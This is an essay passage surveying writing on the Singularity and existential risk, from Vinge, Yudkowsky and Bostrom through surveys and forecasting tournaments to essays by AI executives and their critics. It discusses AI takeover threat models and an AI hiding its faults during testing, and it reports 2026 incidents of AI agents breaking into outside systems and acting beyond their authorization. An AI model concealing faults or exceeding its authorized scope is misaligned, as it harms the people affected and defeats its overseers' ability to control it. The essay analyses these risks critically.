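Vinge imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers cannot make good use of faster hardware. Large automation projects fail, demand for better chips disappears, and neither strong AI nor Drexler's assemblers ever arrive. People in this world would be safe from hostile AI and gray goo, yet Vinge thinks their chances of surviving the century might be worse.

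Vinge's main reason was nuclear war. He thought people were right to fear nuclear terrorism but had forgotten that from 1970 to 1990 the superpowers might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. He considered a return to that standoff very plausible and thought that, combined with environmental stress, it could be a "civilization killer". He doubted the best-known claims about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and destroy harvests, but he did not think anyone knew what the largest possible nuclear exchange would do.

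Kurzweil had taken some encouragement from the fact that no nuclear war had happened. In his talk, Vinge asks how dangerous the nuclear standoff really was. He answers the usual reassurance, that it got us through the twentieth century, by pointing out that we have only one history to learn from. His question is still relevant, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 and China has been expanding its own.

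Vinge sketches two other futures. In one, population falls gently and everyone becomes rich. In the other, which he thinks more plausible, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, and the worst collapse might kill everybody. He recommends self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth, so that one disaster could not end the species. That would require launch costs to fall at least tenfold from their 2007 level of $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. He concedes that cheap access to space is close to a weapon of mass destruction. He also says that settlements would not evade the Singularity, so his remedy for war does not address the danger in his earlier essay.

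### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Vinge treated the Singularity as something that would happen to people, but Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to cause it. In 2000, at the age of twenty, he published a plan online for bringing it about as soon as possible. He saw the dangers of nanotechnology as a reason to hurry, because a superintelligence might be able to prevent a war fought with nanoweapons. Later that year he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

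Yudkowsky at first did not expect a superintelligence to harm people, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. In essays written in 2008, he traced his change of mind to a small doubt about this assumption. If no morality existed that every intelligent mind must discover and obey, programmers would have to give the machine good goals themselves. When he began to work on how they might do this, he found the problem much harder than he had supposed.

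By 2001 Yudkowsky had written a long technical proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which describes the features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need and analyses how its psychology might differ from a human's. He later decided the design was inadequate. His institute also changed direction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute kept "Singularity" in its name until 2013.

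Yudkowsky's history is evidence against the idea that belief in a Singularity prevents people from seeing its dangers. But in 2000 he took one danger very seriously and used it to argue for rushing into another that he had not properly examined.

### Why intelligence need not bring benevolence

Yudkowsky (2008) sets out his mature argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He begins by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

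People misunderstand AI mainly because they imagine a mind like their own. This works well for predicting other people, who all have the same basic kind of brain, but an AI need not share that design. Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as the ability to reach a goal, whatever the goal is, so we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it is highly capable. He remarks that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and nobody concludes from this that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. But people do reason this way when they argue that a superintelligence will cure every disease because it could.

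The danger comes from machines that are indifferent to humans, not ones that hate them. A machine with almost any large goal could use more matter and energy, and human bodies and farmland contain both. Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts of the Singularity reject the film plot in which robots rebel out of malice, and critics who mock that plot miss the actual argument.

Yudkowsky illustrates how well-meant goals go wrong with a proposal from Hibbard, who later criticized Kurzweil. In 2001 Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces and voices, and then making that happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize happiness better than people do and would never mistake a picture for a happy person.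 But a machine that could distinguish the two could still make the pictures if its training had rewarded it for smiles.

One objection to these arguments is that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth, as Yudkowsky himself once believed. Some philosophers think that moral facts exist and that reason can find them. Even if they are right, a superintelligence would also have to care about those facts to act on them, since a mind can understand why something is wrong and do it anyway, as human fraudsters do.

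Yudkowsky's reasoning also has a gap. He is right that possible minds vary enormously and that most of them would not care about us, but engineers do not choose a mind at random. They select, train and test for behaviour they like, and today's language models learn from a huge amount of human writing. His argument shows that an intelligent machine will not necessarily be kind, but it does not establish how likely an unkind one is.

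The main objection came from the economist Robin Hanson, and it concerns speed. Yudkowsky compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each unit of improvement enables the AI to find k further units. If k is less than 1, the total gain is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

The gain stops at 10 units if k is 0.9 and at 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the gain continues until the AI runs out of something it needs. A small design change could therefore make a machine that had seemed manageable impossible to stop.

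Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson thought ability comes from many small innovations, which spread between firms as people trade, copy and change jobs. He therefore thought one project was very unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world in days or weeks. He expected many AIs of similar power to develop side by side, which would give people time to correct the faulty ones.

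Hanson disputes how much harm one badly designed AI could do, not the claim about benevolence. By 2026 several rival companies had systems of similar ability, which is closer to what he expected. But Yudkowsky's runaway starts only when AI can do most of the work of designing its successor, and that has not happened yet, so his prediction remains untested. Having many AIs might not protect people if, like Moravec's robot industries, none of them cared about human welfare.

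### Bostrom's classification of risks

Kurzweil took the idea of existential risk from Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly they affect each person (intensity). A harm is endurable if victims can recover from it, and terminal if it kills them or permanently ruins their prospects.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
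| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom classes a conventional world war as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he says this does not make it acceptable. His existential risks also include some outcomes that leave people alive, such as a permanent world dictatorship. Another is a permanent failure to develop advanced technology, which he thinks would waste most of humanity's potential. By this definition, a broad and lasting ban of the kind many readers thought Joy wanted would be an existential disaster. Readers who don't share Bostrom's hopes for a "posthuman" future can reject that part of the definition and still accept his warnings about extinction.

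Societies learned to deal with epidemics and car crashes by suffering many of them. Bostrom argues that this method fails for existential risks, because a single such disaster leaves nobody able to use the lesson. People must foresee the danger and pay to prevent it, which is hard when they have never experienced anything like it. Markets will also spend too little on prevention, since whoever pays for it gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

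Bostrom is right that people cannot learn from a disaster that kills everyone, but they can sometimes learn from smaller ones that come first. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers set up a direct line between their governments. Scientists can learn from an outbreak that kills thousands, and AI companies from a system that misbehaves on a small scale. This works only if the small failure resembles the large one. If an AI could hide its faults during testing, its makers would draw the wrong conclusions from the tests.

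Bostrom also explains why a danger can be a risk even if it later proves impossible. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. By that standard, gray goo was a risk worth studying in 2002 even if Smalley was right that assemblers cannot work.

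Bostrom lists the ways a sudden disaster could cause extinction, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we may be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered pathogen and accidental gray goo. Natural disease and asteroids come much lower. The list covers accidents, states, small groups and machines with goals of their own more evenly than Kurzweil's chapter on dangers did three years later. Bostrom offers the order as a basis for discussion and does not derive it from data.

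Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He gave no time frame, so nobody can turn the figure into a yearly risk or compare it directly with forecasts for this century.

Much of Bostrom's advice concerned the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that governments should speed up defences such as vaccines and slow down weapons, an approach he called differential technological development. As a last resort, he thought states should use force against a country that refused to control its assemblers. He also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people build defences against nanoweapons quickly, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

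Bostrom's preference for early superintelligence has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, because both men use the danger of nanoweapons as a reason to hurry toward a different danger. If nanoweapons are far off, Bostrom loses most of his reason to hurry.

Bostrom later concentrated on AI, and Fisher and Severini credit his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a huge influence on elite opinion about the risk.

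### The survey of 2008

In July 2008, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' estimates of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median estimates.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
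| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

Participants thought extinction by nanoweapons ten times as likely as extinction by a nanotechnology accident, so they shared Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 concern about deliberate misuse. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the one for a million deaths gives 50 per cent for AI, 20 per cent for nanoweapons and only about 7 per cent for an engineered pandemic. These ratios are rough, because the two medians behind each one may come from different people, but they suggest that participants expected a pandemic to leave survivors and thought an AI disaster quite possibly would not.

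A 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.23 per cent a year. In 2006 the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed 0.1 per cent a year, though only to decide how much weight to give future generations.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the survey. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people took part. Everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, where Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Sandberg and Bostrom omitted blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero probability. If forty people answered a question and ten others left it blank to mean zero, counting those ten would lower the median to about the fifteenth-lowest of the forty answers. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with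 a grain of salt".

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more careful method. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organizers paid participants for accuracy and for persuading one another, but the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent.

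| Cause of extinction | Bostrom's rank, 2002 | Survey, 2008 | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1 | 5% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Superintelligent AI | 4 | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogen | 5 | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All causes | – | 19% | 6% | 1% |

Nanotechnology, once ranked first among these dangers, is no longer listed separately. The abstract of the full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), names AI, nuclear war, biological pathogens and "other causes". In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had also left nanotechnology in a general category, while putting the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. Nanoweapons had not appeared, while AI was improving quickly, but nobody had refuted the argument that nanoweapons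 would be dangerous. The change is a reason for caution about any ranking of future dangers, including the present one with AI at the top, although the case for worrying about AI no longer depends on a hypothetical machine.

The experts in the tournament were not a neutral sample either. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. About half the experts dropped out before the end. The wording of questions may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. Wording probably affects practised forecasters less, but nobody knows how much less, and the same doubt applies to the 2008 survey.

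Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group the same extinction questions in 2025 or 2026. The closest later evidence covers only AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Only about 15 per cent of those invited responded.

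The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament in 2025. It found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate to the other's. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached it that July. Underestimating the pace of AI progress doesn't make a forecaster wrong about whether AI will kill everyone, but people who expected slow progress had less reason to worry about extinction this century.

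The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the next questions to be checked, due by 2030, on nuclear weapons and international health emergencies. Both groups expected about two health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. The results may show which group is better at forecasting five to eight years ahead, a much shorter span than the one to 2100.

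## Singularity writing by AI executives and their critics since 2023

Vinge taught mathematics and Bostrom taught philosophy, and neither was in a position to build the machine he wrote about. After ChatGPT's success, people who run or finance AI companies began publishing their own essays on the Singularity. They can affect the dangers they describe, so readers can compare their essays with their actions.

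### Kurzweil's second account of the peril

Kurzweil, who has worked for Google since 2012, kept his main dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*: human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. Chapter 7, "Peril", covers nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI in about twenty pages, roughly 7 per cent of the main text and the same share as in his 2005 book.

In 2005 Kurzweil ranked AI as the worst danger but hardly explained how it could go wrong. He covered it more fully in 2024, distinguishing misuse, where a machine does what a harmful person wants, from two kinds of misalignment. Programmers may give a machine a goal that differs from what they want, or the machine may learn an undesirable way of reaching the goal.

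He is also less dismissive of technical safeguards. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract adapted for *Time*, Kurzweil (2024) recommends research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows instead of what people want to hear. He admits that honesty may not be enough, because even if a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, the best human player would not entirely understand them. The player can at least see whether the program wins, whereas nobody can try out a superintelligence's plan for a country several times.

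The extract partly fills the largest gap in the 2005 book, which did not discuss two powerful governments arming out of fear of each other. Kurzweil now writes that military powers will have strong incentives to race for superintelligent AI, and that racing makes them more likely to neglect safety. He also asks how much discretion an AI should have if people order it to stop an incoming nuclear attack, since a system able to do that could also launch one.

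But he uses the rivalry to argue against banning autonomous weapons. He asks whether you would want your side to obey a ban if the enemy sent intelligent war machines against you. That is an argument against disarming unilaterally, which few supporters of a treaty propose. He is right that the major powers have refused a ban, as the United States and Russia confirmed by voting against the UN resolution of 2025. He doesn't consider what inspections or concessions might persuade them to accept one.

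Much of his remedy is unchanged. He still hopes that market acceptance will keep AI beneficial, and he repeats almost word for word his 2005 claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us. His own paragraph on the arms race undermines this, because armies adopt weapons without consumer approval and a government that fears losing a war may accept a system that no customer would buy.

Kurzweil offers the history of nuclear weapons as reassurance, saying that our species "found the wisdom to refrain from using" them. The United States used two in 1945, and if he means the years since then, luck deserves some of the credit. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. It is hard to know whether an automated system would have made the same judgement, which is a good reason to take Kurzweil's question about discretion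 more seriously than his reassurance.

The biggest change is that Kurzweil now expects medical nanobots after human-level AI instead of before it. AI, the danger he thought hardest to control, therefore comes first in his forecast.

The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* grants that Kurzweil recognizes existential risks but finds in the book a "general lack of suspicion" about the motives of states and companies. For example, he regrets that Meta stopped work on a device that could tell what words its users were thinking. The reviewer also recalls that when Joe Rogan pressed Kurzweil about AI surveillance in an interview, Kurzweil answered by talking about imperfections in phones. The criticism is sound on surveillance but a little unfair on war, where Kurzweil does expect governments to behave badly. Another critic, quoted by the review aggregator Book Marks, complains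 that he surrounds his darker speculations with "conditional assurances too broad to satisfy any non-optimized brain".

### Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. It names Kurzweil among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. It also lists enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) shows that the first enemy listed is "existential risk", an idea Kurzweil had discussed in part of a chapter.

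Andreessen argues for developing AI quickly because he expects it to prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics. 404 Media quotes him as calling it "a form of murder" to impede AI. Axios thought his argument would have been powerful if he had not named enemies.

The argument from lives can be put into numbers. About 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would cost 31 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

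31 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 per cent.

That is a small change compared with the median estimates for extinction by AI, which were 5 per cent in the 2008 survey and 3 per cent in the 2022 survey. Delay may not reduce the risk, as More argued against Joy. But Andreessen needs to show that it doesn't, or that the risk is negligible, before he can call delay murder.

Four months before the manifesto, Andreessen had tried to show that the danger from AI is negligible. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World" argued that a machine will not decide to kill humanity because it is not alive and has no evolved urge to survive. That argument applies to robots that rebel, as in films, but not to the machine Yudkowsky describes, which is merely indifferent to people. In the same essay, Andreessen accepted that criminals and hostile states would misuse AI, and he wanted defenders to use it against cyberattacks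 and biological weapons. The essay is therefore a better guide to his views on danger than the manifesto is. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus claimed the word "optimist" for Andreessen's critics, replying that it should mean working for a good future, "not just declaring that one is inevitable".

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen the next month in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", as Fortune (2023) reported. Buterin agrees that delay does harm and points out that life expectancy rose over the twentieth century despite two world wars. But he thinks that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. He also fears that robot armies would remove a check on dictators, who have always needed soldiers willing to obey.

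Vitalik Buterin proposes speeding up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for "acceleration" and "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" or "differential". The idea clearly derives from Bostrom's differential technological development.

Airborne disease shows how the mechanism works. Buterin wants cleaner indoor air, early detection, and vaccines that people could take as a nasal spray within a month of an outbreak. Suppose that clean air halves the number of people each patient infects. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new cases is smaller by a factor of

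2^10 = 1,024.

Filtering indoor air works against a virus that nobody has identified, and a terrorist cannot turn an air filter into a weapon. Few buildings filter their air this way, and people also infect each other at close range, so halving transmission everywhere would be difficult. Even a smaller reduction would give vaccine makers more time.

Kurzweil and Buterin both reject broad bans, blame regulators for delaying medicines and want defences ready before an attack. The Kurzweil Library quotes Kurzweil as saying in 2003 that GNR technologies "cannot be stopped", which left defence as the only course. They differ on who should control the defences. Kurzweil accepts police surveillance and trapdoors in encryption. Buterin distrusts any plan that gives a few people great power, and he wants open-source medicines and stronger encryption. Kurzweil also thinks a defence must be more intelligent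 than the threat, but cleaning the air does not require that.

Buterin is most convincing on disease and least convincing on AI. He cites smog and the ozone layer among past successes, and he rightly says that these recoveries took deliberate effort, such as the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But people had decades to notice the harm from smog and ozone loss and respond, and they might not have that long with a superintelligent machine.

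He recognized the difficulty himself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and a podcast, he explained when a small lead becomes dangerous. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between a leader and a follower stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio rises. Take a simple case in which capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), so that it would become infinite at time T. A rival following the same path d months behind is then weaker by a factor of

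1 + d/(T − t).

A developer with a one-month lead is only 8 per cent more capable than its rival a year before T, but twice as capable a month before and about five times as capable a week before. In practice, developers would run out of chips or energy before T, but the leader might already have won. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, which Gubrud also feared in 1997.

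By January 2025 Buterin had added measures that are not purely defensive. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he wanted legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI. He also wanted governments to be able to order a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Industrial AI chips would keep working only if several international bodies authorized them each week. If the computing power available for AI doubles every six months, such a cut would return it to its level of between twenty months and a little over three years earlier.

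In Merkle's broadcast architecture for replicators, the machine also stops when the signal stops. The two designs have a similar weakness, since a government could build chips without the control, and the bodies that send the signal would hold the kind of central power that Buterin distrusts. Buterin tried to limit that power by making the authorization apply to all the chips or none, so that nobody could switch off only a rival's machines.

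### Counting the dangers in *The Gentle Singularity*

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He expects robots that can build other robots and hopes that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable".

The essay has about 1,700 words. It warns in one clause that a small misalignment could cause great harm in a system with hundreds of millions of users, and in another it mentions whole classes of jobs disappearing. Its only sustained passage on danger, which includes a concession that there are "serious challenges" and a two-step plan, runs to about 225 words. That is 13 per cent of the essay, nearly twice the share that Kurzweil gave the subject in either book.

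That share overstates Altman's attention to danger, though, because much of the passage concerns how to distribute the benefits. He never mentions weapons, pathogens, war or extinction, and he describes no one who intends harm. He must have known of these dangers. In 2015 he wrote on the same blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in May 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A short essay need not repeat everything its author believes, but this one proposes a "best path forward", and readers need to know which dangers that path is meant to avoid.

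His first step is to "solve the alignment problem", so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term, but he gives no method for doing this. His examples of misaligned AI are social media feeds that keep people scrolling against their own wishes. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, points out that these feeds work quite well for the companies that run them. The companies know how to make feeds that serve users better and choose not to, so the example is more about business incentives than about how hard it is to control a superhuman machine.

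Altman's second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated. He accepts that some things "will go really wrong" but trusts society to learn and adapt. Zvi objects that people cannot adapt to something that kills them. The same objection applies to Garreau's Prevail scenario, which also relies on people adapting.

Cheap superintelligence would also be available to the few people who want to kill millions. Altman's second step therefore increases the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, unless the first step works so well that the machines refuse to help them. The two steps conflict here because giving users more freedom makes it harder to guarantee that no system will help a murderer.

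Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reads Altman's essay as claiming that AI is "all upside". That goes too far, since Altman mentions lost jobs and serious challenges. But judged by the dangers it omits, the essay is more open to the charge of neglect than anything Kurzweil wrote after 1998.

### Dario Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, wrote about the promise of AI and its dangers in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, covers the promise. In it he suggests that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He says at the start that he thinks most people underestimate the risks, but that he is leaving them aside to describe a good outcome. Zvi criticizes both this essay and Altman's for dismissing the hard questions, though Amodei at least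 tells readers what he has left out.

Amodei's section on peace does raise one danger. He wants democracies to secure a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that join them. He hopes this would isolate authoritarian governments and eventually leave them no reason to compete. Gubrud's argument suggests instead that a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack while it still can.

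Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came fifteen months later. In it he argues that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", although politicians had become more interested in AI's opportunities. He also says, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, that AI may be only one or two years from the point where one generation of systems builds the next without human help. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* compares the first essay to a travel brochure and the second to a survival manual. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the second essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

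He covers machines that act on their own goals, individuals who use AI to destroy, governments or companies that use it to seize power, and economic disruption. His range is close to that of Bostrom's 2002 list, except that nanotechnology is almost absent. He names the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power, but also includes democratic governments and, with some embarrassment, AI companies such as his own.

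Amodei takes the title of his section on individuals, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's *Wired* article, and quotes a long passage from it on weapons that need neither rare materials nor large facilities. He adds that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to engineer a plague has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the discipline for such training. AI could give the would-be killer the expert's abilities.

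Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 8,000 people in the world want to kill millions, and that one in 10,000 of them is able to. The expected number with both the motive and the ability is 0.8. If AI makes one in a hundred of them able, that number rises to 80, even if the world trains no more biologists. Counting people with laboratory skills would not reveal this increase.

The evidence for the argument is still weak, because AI seems so far to have helped trained scientists more than beginners. Amodei could reply that he is describing where the trend leads, and that defences built only after there is proof will come too late.

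His remedies are more specific than Kurzweil's or Altman's. They include filters that detect requests about biological weapons, and he says these filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He also supports compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but not to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

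Amodei called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep developing it if democratic ones agreed to wait. Vinge had said much the same in 1993.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

Eight months later Amodei changed his position. The subject was already public by then, since the letter "Pacing the Frontier" had called for slower development in July. AI agents had also broken into outside organizations' systems that year and taken other actions their operators had not authorized. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence.

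In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them and coordinate with each other on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. International cooperation would address the objection he raised in January, at least in principle, because authoritarian states would be part of the agreement. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

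Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company may find faults that its managers would prefer not to mention, and they could build the trust that a later agreement would need. But their presence doesn't slow development, and the measures that would slow it depend on rivals and governments.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, did not join in. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Such a delay can address faults that a company has found and is willing to fix, but not pressure from competitors, who may release a similar model in the meantime. His refusal also matters to the others, because a company that slowed down while Meta continued would fall behind.

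### Warning of the danger while building it

Joy complained in 2000 that nobody makes money by publicizing the dangers. Amodei and Altman have publicized them while their companies earned tens of billions of dollars a year. Some critics conclude that the warnings are insincere, while others think they are sincere and that this makes building AI harder to excuse.

Andreessen made the first criticism in 2023. He compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because rules that only large companies can afford would protect them from smaller competitors. The motive is plausible, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But this motive explains requests for a licensing system, which might protect Anthropic and OpenAI, better than requests for a general slowdown, which would postpone the products that their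 investors are paying for.

A warning can be true even if its author profits from it. A better reason for distrust is that the executives choose what to disclose, and outsiders often cannot check it.

The usual defence against the second criticism is that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. This defence works only if the safety a careful company adds outweighs the extra speed it brings to the race. OpenAI's founders used this reasoning in 2015, when they worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders used it again after leaving OpenAI. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to fear, so when every developer reasons this way, together they create the race they use as an excuse.

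Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters, it shelved a model it had planned to release publicly in October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. These were real sacrifices, but they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company.

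Anthropic's record is mixed too. In February 2026, a month after Amodei's long warning, it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company eased its restrictions to avoid falling behind. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after "We Must Pace the Frontier" and Mythos 5.2 in November.

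None of this strictly contradicts the essay, because Amodei asked the industry to slow down together and did not offer to stop alone. A company can consistently believe that only a joint slowdown would help, but this is also a comfortable position, because the company does not have to do anything until everybody else agrees. Companies can show that they mean it by supporting rules that would bind them as well as their rivals. On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. But on 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

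## The objection that distant dangers crowd out present ones

Some critics think AI catastrophe is the wrong subject, so even a binding law against it would not satisfy them. They say Singularity writing, including its warnings, draws attention away from harm that people already suffer.

### John Horgan and the work left undone

The science journalist John Horgan made this objection in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and said scientists and engineers should be working on the world's real problems, including terrorism, nuclear proliferation, poverty, famine, climate change and AIDS. A year later, in an essay quoted by *Scientific American*, he wrote that the last thing humanity needed was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

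Horgan accuses the Singularity movement of being religious rather than scientific and of wasting people's time. Either accusation could be true without the other. Kurzweil answered only the first, saying that his predictions rest on data about the exponential growth of computing and that his critics wrongly expect progress to be linear.

Kurzweil can answer the second accusation only with his forecasts, in which the same technologies solve the problems on Horgan's list. In February 2008 he predicted that solar power could meet all the world's energy needs within twenty years, because its use was doubling every two years. By 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Solar power grew faster than most official forecasts, but people who relied on Kurzweil's date would have done too little about climate change.

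Horgan did not name any engineer who had given up famine relief to work on the Singularity, and the Singularity Institute was a small charity in 2008. Two items on his list, terrorism and nuclear weapons, also appear in Kurzweil's chapter on dangers. The broad antiviral drugs and blood testing that Kurzweil wanted would help against natural diseases too.

Horgan returned to the subject in 2010 in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, where he based his argument on slow scientific progress. He argued that the human genome had led to few treatments in the ten years since its first draft, and that neuroscientists kept finding the brain more complicated than they had thought. The website Singularity Hub published a reply that year. But Horgan's 2010 post does not mention neglected problems, so even a complete refutation of it would not answer his 2008 complaint.

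### Alfred Nordmann on "if" and "then"

In *If and Then*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) describes how a remote possibility can take over a present debate. The argument starts with "if" a technology becomes possible and ends with a "then" about what must be done now. Along the way, people stop asking whether the "if" is true. For example, if doctors could ever end ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. People who shorten this argument accuse anyone who questions the research today of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Andreessen's claim that impeding AI is a form of murder works in the same way.

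Nordmann calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people should not squander on incredible futures. He would rather they examine deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch. The Soft Machines blog post *Against nanoethics*, about a talk Nordmann gave, describes his point as one about opportunity cost.

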